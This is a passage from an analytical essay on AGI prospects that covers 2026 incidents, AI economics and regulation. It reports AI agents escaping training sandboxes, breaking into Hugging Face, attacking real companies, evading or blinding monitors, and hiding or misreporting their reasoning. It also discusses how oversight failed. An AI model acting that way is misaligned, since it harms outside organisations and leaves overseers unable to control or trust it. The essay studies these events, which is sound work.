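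Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did similar things in roughly 30% of runs. People who expect failures only to delay AGI would predict this kind of improvement, though Anthropic is cautious about it. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

Better configuration would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but not a fifth one involving its models. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

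### Poor supervision or misaligned models

Hattiangadi and colleagues think talk of models "going rogue" is misleading. In their view, language models don't have intentions, so they can't disobey anyone, and what happened at Hugging Face was reward hacking. Much simpler machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners, do this too. OpenAI trained its models to be persistent, gave them the resources to persist, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks without enough supervision. When the tasks seemed impossible, the models predictably kept going. Hattiangadi and colleagues take the facts of the case from a post by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who also emphasises reward hacking and OpenAI's poor supervision.

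Others see the same events as evidence that the systems are capable but misaligned, meaning they don't reliably do what their developers intend. Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher who cites the break-ins and says developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". On this view, leaving a capable agent unsupervised is a mistake, but a well-aligned agent would have stopped even without supervision. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

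These readings overlap more than one would expect from the debate between their supporters. OpenAI treats reward hacking as a form of misalignment, and it blames both the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. Hattiangadi and colleagues are right that OpenAI is responsible, but it would be just as responsible if the models were misaligned. The practical disagreement is over whether better supervision will be enough as models become more capable.

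There is good evidence that supervision helps. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in the company's own incidents.

There is also evidence that supervision has limits. One of Anthropic's slower monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review earlier that year by METR and the safety lab Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws affecting its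 production safeguards.

On 20 September, two months after OpenAI began tightening its controls, another agent got onto the internet during training and reached a public chatbot. If every escape, including this one, counts as poor supervision however hard the company was trying, that explanation can never be wrong, and we can't use it to judge whether good supervision is achievable.

### What a break-in says about ability

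Neither reading gives much reason to think AGI is infeasible. If the main problem was supervision, the failure was in the set-up around the models. If the main problem was misalignment, the models may be too dangerous to sell or even to train, but that doesn't make them incapable. We also can't infer how well a model can do a task from whether it has intentions, since a chess program can win without wanting to. Hattiangadi and colleagues' doubts about AGI therefore have to rest on their other argument, that nobody can describe the route to it.

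An AI system's actions can reflect poor aims or poor judgement and still require a lot of skill. Reward hacking itself requires little ability. OpenAI gives the example of an old game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. But breaking into Hugging Face required finding flaws that nobody had reported, combining several of them and sustaining the work for days.

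Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence of ability because the models already had internet access and didn't have to escape a sandbox first, though they still had to get into other organisations' systems. The cases reveal more about the models' judgement, since Anthropic could rerun them and change what the model saw.

One objection is that OpenAI's agents succeeded through numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that a single run has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent runs finds it is:

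1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the agents can share messages, they can all use what one of them discovers. The break-in therefore shows what a large group of copies can do, not that one copy of the model is as good as an expert hacker. The group's ability still matters because most definitions of AGI don't require a single copy to work alone, and human experts rely on colleagues too. Running many copies is expensive, though, and OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used an extremely large amount of reasoning.

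Hacking is also the kind of easily checked work that AI already does best, so even an impressive break-in is weak evidence about whether a model could run a school.

The strongest evidence against AGI in these incidents is the models' bad judgement. OpenAI's agents worked for days to satisfy a check that didn't exist, and at least one followed an order from a stranger on a message board. Mythos 5 explained away plain signs that it was attacking real computers. If AGI has to know when a task isn't worth finishing, these models lacked an ability it needs. But this gap would be evidence of a limit only if it persisted, and the fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation suggests that it may be shrinking.

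On balance, the Hugging Face breach is slight evidence that AGI is attainable. Suppose the probability of such a breach is 0.6 if AGI is attainable and 0.5 otherwise. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that AGI is unattainable should then lower that estimate to about 17%. These numbers are only illustrative, but it is hard to find plausible ones that would change the estimate much in either direction.

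### How much time the incidents cost

OpenAI's delays are easier to date than Anthropic's. The table separates work that stopped from work that continued. Reinforcement learning, which appears several times, means training a model by trial and error, with rewards for good results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or restricted | What went on |
|---|---|---|
| From about 20 July | Research runs in which its top models could execute code or use online tools | A limited and more secure way of running code, restored fairly quickly |
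| Two weeks, ending by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research and customer products |
| 7 August | Development of Astra, which OpenAI slowed because of its hacking ability | Tests of Astra and its safeguards |
| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, still on hold on 26 August, and many Astra projects | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
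| 3 September | Astra's strongest hacking abilities, limited to trusted testers | General release of GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | The affected training run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Security tests, in which AI agents tried to break out |
| From 1 October | Live internet access during frontier training | Training in offline environments |

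The two pauses add up to at most 25 days. That total overstates the second pause, because OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run and later extended the pause to its other top models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) explains. If time horizons double every three months, losing 25 days would leave them about 17% shorter on a given date than they would otherwise have been. The delay would hardly change a forecast of AGI in 2035.

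The largest training run probably lost more time. OpenAI's August posts give no restart date. If the run was paused from the discovery in July until training resumed on 1 October, it lost about ten weeks, or more if it restarted later.

The break-in caused only part of this delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, which had no part in the break-in, might be dangerously good at hacking as reasons for slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, so some of the work would presumably have happened without the break-in.

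A pause in training also doesn't necessarily delay a release by the same amount. Suppose a model needs ten more weeks of training and six weeks of safety tests. A two-week pause delays the release by two weeks if all work stops, but not at all if staff can do two weeks' worth of the safety tests during the pause. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing, and the company moved some staff to security and alignment work that its models needed before release.

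The release dates are consistent with this. Astra came out less than four weeks after OpenAI said it was slowing the model down. Nobody outside the company knows when it would otherwise have come out, so the actual delay could be longer than the dates suggest. By late November customers could also use its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic seems to have lost less time than OpenAI. Like OpenAI, it paused some evaluations while it added monitoring. But in mid-August it said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September it had released updated versions of Fable and Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Since the two companies didn't stop together, the delay to the field was probably shorter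 than the delay to OpenAI.

### The costs that remain after a pause

The permanent changes may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. In August it estimated that monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the model use being monitored. With a fixed supply of computing power, it can do about a sixth less of that work:

1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 17%

If computing power for this work were the only thing limiting progress, development would lose two months in every year. The real loss should be smaller, because only some work needs such heavy monitoring and OpenAI may find methods that need less computing power. Unlike a pause, this loss continues until somebody reduces it.

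The ban on live internet access also has no fixed end date. OpenAI will keep it until it thinks its safeguards are good enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company had its own agents attack the few connections it had kept open for purposes such as logging, and the agents found flaws in almost all of them. Offline training presumably makes it harder to teach a model to use live websites and services, although a stored copy of the web may be enough for many tasks.

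OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is to match the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, in which a company must present evidence that a system is safe. If each new model needs a new safety case, every generation will take longer to develop.

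Repeated pauses would add up. A company that lost two weeks of training every two months would take about 30% longer to finish the same training. OpenAI's second pause came about two months after the Hugging Face discovery, but two pauses are too few to establish a rate.

Some of the safety work is ordinary debugging and might speed up development. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken or impossible task instead of pursuing it by any available means. An agent that stops at an impossible task uses less computing power than one that attacks another company for days without improving its score.

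### AGI that nobody can buy

A more lasting effect of the incidents could be that companies keep their best models to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use.

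According to the sources, the models are hard to contain in tests, and some of the most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. If so, monitors that rely on written reasoning will become less useful. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

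The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't test the models, but there is some public evidence of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Still, the sources don't describe machines that far surpass people in virtually every field, and Mills reports that the internal models have not reached that point.

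A company may also keep a model internal for ordinary reasons, and an unreleased model isn't necessarily dangerous or much better than what customers already have. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Model 2's improvement was also smaller than the earlier one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

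AGI could still exist inside a company without being on sale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, each with its own safeguards. A developer could deploy a model only internally, use it to write software, design experiments and train the next model, and sell the results without giving customers access to the model.

Such a system could count as AGI under OpenAI's charter but not under the expert panel's definition, which requires commercial availability. A forecaster using the panel's definition could correctly say that AGI had not arrived while employees at one company were already working with a system that met the charter's definition.

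If companies keep their best models internal, the mistakes customers see come from weaker or older systems, so failures in public products are a less reliable guide to what AI can do. The internal models' mistakes may also go unnoticed. Anthropic didn't discover its January incident until August, when it was collecting records for METR, and the public learned of it in September.

Keeping a model off the market wouldn't prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same general point to Mills, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". A company that never released its AGI would still have to decide whether it could safely keep training and using it.

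## Whether unreliable AI can pay for the road to AGI

AI companies need money to keep training new models. Much of it comes from investors, who expect to earn it back from customers, and those customers are paying for the systems that exist now. If those systems make too many mistakes to be worth their price, progress towards AGI could slow for lack of money even if there is no technical barrier.

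### How mistakes become costs

A company that uses unreliable AI has to pay someone to check every result, because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. Staff then have to redo the work that fails. If they miss a mistake, the company may have to compensate somebody. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had wrongly said that people could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling.

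Insurance covers some of these losses, but AI is hard to insure. Insurers rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Customers who get a bad answer may also leave, and their lost business never appears in the accounts as an AI expense. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes argues that the possible damage grows as companies give agents more autonomy and access to real systems.

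A simple formula combines most of these costs. Suppose a company runs an AI system on a task, checks the result, and tries again until a result passes. Each run costs *c* and each check costs *r*. If a result passes with probability *p*, the company needs 1/p runs on average, so it spends (c + r)/p to get one result it accepts. A fraction *q* of accepted results still hide an error, and each hidden error costs *L*. The expected cost of an accepted result is:

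(c + r)/p + qL

Suppose it costs $10 to run an AI system on a task and $30 to check the result, half of the results pass, and 1% of those that pass hide an error. Each accepted result then takes two runs and two checks on average, which cost $80. If a hidden error costs $2,000, it adds an average of $20 per accepted result, for a total of $100. If a hidden error costs $200,000, the same error rate adds $2,000, and the total is $2,080, about 21 times as much.

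The table shows what happens to the two totals if one thing improves.

| Improvement | Total if an error costs $2,000 | Total if an error costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $2,080 |
| Runs become free | $80 | $2,060 |
| Checks cost half as much | $70 | $2,050 |
| 90% of results pass, not 50% | $64 | $2,044 |
| 0.1% of accepted results hide an error, not 1% | $82 | $280 |

Almost any improvement to a model helps when its errors cost little. But when errors are expensive, giving the model away would save the customer only 1%, and only reducing hidden errors helps much. So lower prices alone won't sell AI for work like designing bridges or choosing cancer treatments.

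Better checking can reduce hidden errors, but it costs money. Suppose a specialist charges $300 to review each result that has passed the first check, and catches nine in ten of the remaining errors. The total in the expensive case falls from $2,080 to about $580. More than half of that is the specialist's fee, so the company is still paying mainly for human work.

People make hidden errors too, which helps the case for AI. If a professional charges $500 for the task and 0.5% of the results hide an error, the AI system is cheaper when:

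80 + 0.01L < 500 + 0.005L

This is true whenever *L* is below $84,000, so an AI system with twice the professional's error rate can still be the better buy for a lot of work.

The formula underestimates the cost of using AI on some tasks because it assumes that the system will eventually succeed if it keeps trying. METR found that GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt. In such cases, the company pays for several useless runs and then pays a person to do the task anyway.

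### Why code sells

Programming is among the fields in the table where AI errors are easiest to deal with, because tests are easy to run and most mistakes can be undone. Programmers can also discard a failed attempt without anyone outside the company knowing.

Cognition, which makes coding agents, built FrontierCode 2.0, a test that grades AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the software. The best score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) was 49.1%, for Fable 5.2. That is close to the 50% in the example above, and would raise the $100 total by only about a dollar. A programmer who can reject bad changes quickly may do well with an assistant that is right half the time. However, the score is only a rough guide to *p*, and gives little information about *q*, the share of accepted changes that later turn out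 to be faulty. *q* matters more than *p* for software that runs a bank or an aircraft.

Business users who don't use Claude for coding spend an average of under $75 a month on it, according to Anthropic's IPO filing, as Rijo reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). That would buy less than three hours of work at $25 an hour, the limit set by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Most of these users presumably use Claude as an aid rather than a replacement for a colleague.

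The filing also says that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. If that lowered the cost of a run from $10 to $6, the totals in the example would fall from $100 to $92 and from $2,080 to $2,072. Cheaper models are therefore likely to increase sales where AI already sells well, but to have little effect on sales for high-stakes work.

### Klarna's reversal and the business surveys

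Klarna, a Swedish payments company, moved much of its customer service to AI and then partly reversed the change. Its assistant, which used OpenAI's technology, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of the company's chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, announced that it was recruiting people again (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

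PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes Siemiatkowski as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". In terms of the formula, Klarna focused on the cost of a run and gave too little weight to *qL*, which for a payments company includes the loss of customers who leave.

Klarna kept using AI, however. Siemiatkowski wanted customers to be able to reach a person whenever they liked, but the company had AI answer the easy questions. By early 2026, Klarna estimated that its assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra.

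Surveys suggest that many companies were disappointed by AI. In an IBM survey that Ivanova cites, only one AI project in four delivered the promised return, and companies expanded even fewer across the business. S&P Global Market Intelligence found in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. In 2026 the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% reported cost savings below 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' worry about AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

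These figures support only limited conclusions. The IBM question compares projects with what someone promised, and people selling new technology promise a lot. Ordinary software projects often disappoint too. A company that cuts its costs by 8% falls in Bain's 40%, but the AI may still have saved it much more than it cost. The projects in the 2025 surveys also used much weaker models than those now on sale.

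### What the leading labs earn

Customers' spending is a better test than their survey answers, and it has grown very quickly. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That was about 12 times its revenue in the same quarter a year earlier, based on the growth rate that 24/7 Wall St. (2026) gives in *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*. By the end of October, its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

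OpenAI earned $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But at the end of November its run rate was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had expected, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. OpenAI is privately held, so these numbers come from leaks, and it declined to explain how it calculates its run rate.

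Whether the labs make money depends on which costs one counts. Anthropic had a third-quarter operating loss that 24/7 Wall St. puts at $567 million, or about 3% of revenue. A few days before that result came out, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had called the company profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. He also pointed out that the $80 billion loss in its filing came from revaluing notes as its shares rose, not from spending. OpenAI is in a weaker position and expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, Forlini reports.

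Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of it by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. Spread evenly, that is about $108 billion a year, a third more than its October run rate. Anthropic can pay this if its revenue keeps growing at even a fraction of its recent pace. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI has computing commitments of about $750 billion up to the end of the decade. Spread evenly, that is roughly $180 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow to more than three and a half times its current run rate to cover computing alone, and it has not grown in the past two months.

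In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Gary Marcus (2025) predicted that many AI companies would never earn back their investment. He thought unreliability would disappoint customers, and that companies would have to compete on price because they knew roughly the same recipe. He expected a major correction, "possibly soon". It has not come in the 21 months since, and Anthropic's twelvefold growth suggests that customers will pay for AI that makes mistakes.

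Marcus's point about competition has held up better. OpenAI's growth stalled partly because users didn't like GPT-6.2 and had good alternatives from Anthropic and Google. When customers can switch easily, it's hard for any lab to charge much more than its running costs. Labs would have this problem even if their models never made a mistake, so a lab's financial trouble isn't necessarily a sign that its technology is unreliable.

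### Who carries the risk

The labs rent much of their computing power from larger companies, which are building data centres on the assumption that demand will keep growing. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their businesses no longer bring in enough cash to cover their investments.

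These companies have therefore turned to borrowing. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts the total potential exposure of six companies, the five above and SpaceX, at just over $4 trillion, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). This figure is the sum of debts, leases, guarantees and other promises, not a forecast of losses.

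The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Circular financing means the same companies are on both sides of a deal. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic and also rent it computing power. If Anthropic's sales fell, they could lose money on their Anthropic shares and their data centres at once, and lenders who financed the data centres could lose money too.

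This happened on a small scale on 4 December, after the news about OpenAI's revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%, although Nvidia's shares were also under pressure after its chief executive appeared before a Senate committee the day before. Forlini reports that OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its price. But investors have not turned against AI in general. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, two weeks before the CoreWeave and Nvidia shares fell.

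### How a crash would slow research

A fall in investment wouldn't stop the leading labs immediately. OpenAI has about $130 billion, enough for nearly three years at this year's rate of spending, though that rate is due to rise. Anthropic had $131 billion even before it sold shares to the public, according to Mowshowitz. Smaller labs have less money in reserve. A large company with other businesses could also decide that AI research was no longer worth the expense, as General Motors did with Cruise.

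A crash in AI funding would mainly affect computing power. Suppose a lab needs eight times as much computing power as it has today to reach some goal. If its supply doubles every year, it will get there in three years. If better methods also halve the amount it needs every year, it will get there in a year and a half. If a crash stops the lab from buying more chips, better methods alone will take three years, which is twice as long.

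The real delay would probably be longer, since researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need computing power. Bankruptcies could partly offset the delay, because whoever buys a failed data-centre company's chips cheaply can rent them out cheaply. After the telecoms crash of 2001, internet companies benefited for years from fibre-optic cable that bankrupt firms had laid. AI chips go out of date much faster than cable, so cheap chips would help for only a few years.

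Many forecasts of AGI leave out the possibility of a crash. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses AI revenue as one of three ways to estimate when AI could take over coding at a leading lab, and the three give similar dates. But its forecasts assume that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. Someone who thinks a crash is likely should expect later dates, even if they agree with everything else in the model.

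### The funding collapses of the 1970s and late 1980s

AI research has lost its funding twice before, both times in large part because it failed to deliver. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for Britain's Science Research Council arguing that AI had fallen far short of its promises. He said that programs that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. Afterward, only a handful of British universities still received funding for AI research.

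In the United States, Congress had been pressing the military to pay only for research with a clear military use. DARPA, the military's research agency, had funded a five-year programme to build computers that understood speech. In 1976 Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the programme's target of recognising about 1,000 words. But it was slow and understood only sentences that followed a restricted grammar, and DARPA did not pay for a follow-up.

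Funding recovered in the 1980s, when companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. Some saved money, including XCON, which Digital Equipment used to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed. But the company's staff had to keep rewriting thousands of rules as products changed, and expert systems could fail badly on cases their designers hadn't foreseen. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed, because ordinary workstations had become good enough and cost less. DARPA cut its AI spending sharply at about the same time.

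Neither collapse ended the work. DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, eight years after dropping it. By then James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach to speech at Carnegie Mellon, had continued their work at IBM and founded their own company. In 1997 the company released a program that could take dictation at normal speaking speed. Neural networks made important advances around the time of the second collapse. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the training method that modern AI still uses, and by the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read cheques.

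Hand-written expert systems never regained their central place in AI, and nobody went back to building the special computers. If today's investment collapsed, another design might likewise replace language models, and a sceptic like Marcus would consider that an improvement.

It is hard to say how much the cuts delayed AI research. The gaps in public funding lasted about ten years in Britain and eight for speech research at DARPA, but computers in the 1970s were too slow for most of what researchers wanted to do, so some of those years would have been lost anyway. When neural networks broke through in image recognition in 2012, they ran on graphics chips that manufacturers had developed for video games, so AI researchers benefited from decades of investment made for other purposes.

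That is less likely to happen again, because AI is now the main reason for building the most advanced chips. In the 1970s a research group could survive on a few salaries and a shared computer, while a leading lab now needs billions of dollars of equipment. A crash today could therefore slow frontier research more than the earlier ones did. But AI now has more paying customers than ever before, and many of them would keep using existing models, which would give the surviving companies some income for research.

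If private investors lost interest in AGI, a government that feared falling behind a rival might pay for it instead. AI's revival in the 1980s owed a lot to Japan, whose government announced a plan in 1981 to build a new generation of intelligent computers. Britain and the United States responded with large programmes in 1983, only ten years after Lighthill's report.

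## Whether governments or agreements would stop AGI

Governments may fund AGI because they fear falling behind a rival, but they can also forbid it. The 2026 break-ins led to investigations, bills and plans for international rules within a few months. Most of these would change how companies sell or use AI, and very few would stop anyone from building it.

### What each kind of law would stop

A ban on building or using a certain kind of system can stop its development if the legal definition covers the system and inspectors can find out who is building one. A licensing scheme can also stop development if companies need the government's permission before training a model, but if they need it only before selling one, they can still use an unlicensed model internally.

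Limits on computing power are fairly easy to check, since a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. A limit on capability avoids that problem, but a company may have to build a model before anyone can measure what it can do.

Liability makes developers pay for harm but doesn't forbid anything, so a company that expects to earn more than it pays will carry on. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, has proposed a duty of care requiring developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. A duty owed only to users might not have covered the July breach, because Hugging Face was a bystander.

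### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Governments can also enforce laws they already have. By the end of September, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 14 October it sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages, demanding documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

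The demands gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its orders can apply to finished models. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models because the company had misled users about their photos. But this power depends on a link to consumers, so it is harder to use against a research model that is never sold, and such a model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, which would fall well short of stopping their development.

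In October the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair helps lead, also announced that all AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. Reporting rules don't stop development either, but they would give a future regulator better evidence than the public has now.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants to go much further. In August he wrote to the heads of AI companies, asking them to pause development and warning that lawmakers would step in if they didn't (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people, a higher threshold than AGI.

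The bill combines three of the routes above. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on "advanced" systems, which Stan (2026) describes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written its rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

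The ban might cover AGI too. The sponsors' own summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Stan, however, reports that the bill's text defines it as AI that outperforms people in most domains. If matching people is enough, the bill would permanently ban AGI. Chen's group, who think existing language models already qualify as AGI, would presumably say that companies are already doing what the bill prohibits.

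The threshold for the pause is also lower than it sounds. At the figures Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10¹⁵ operations a second and $2.50 an hour, a training run of that size would cost:

10²⁵ / 10¹⁵ / 3,600 × $2.50 ≈ $7 million

The real cost would be perhaps two or three times as much, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Even so, the pause would affect many companies besides the leading labs. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define advanced systems, according to the website Congress Docket.

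Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, but that it faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

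Senator Sanders has also proposed, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, halting the construction of AI data centres until Congress agrees on safeguards (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). That would limit the growth of computing power in the United States, but companies could still train models in existing data centres or build new ones abroad.

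### Europe postpones, Britain proposes

The European Union has the most detailed AI law, but it has delayed part of it. The AI Act puts duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026), six days after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face. Officials had been working on the amendment since 2025, so it wasn't a response to the breach, but it shows that an alarming incident doesn't automatically make the rules stricter.

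The high-risk duties wouldn't block AGI even if they applied today. A company could train an AGI and sell it for programming while waiting for permission to use it in hospitals. The same amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026. European lawmakers can evidently agree quickly on a ban that covers one harmful use without restricting the underlying technology.

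On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, in his speech *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

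| Measure | Route | What it could stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Existing consumer law | Deceptive or unfair practices, and possibly some products | Investigation under way |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, pause and licences | Development and release | Proposed, with little chance in this Congress |
| Halt to new American data centres | Limit on computing power | Growth in training capacity | Proposed |
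| Blackburn's duty of care | Liability | Nothing directly | Proposed |
| EU high-risk duties | Rules for particular uses | Uses that break the rules | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Manchester Compact | International principles | Depends on the final text | Proposed for 2027 |

### What voters want

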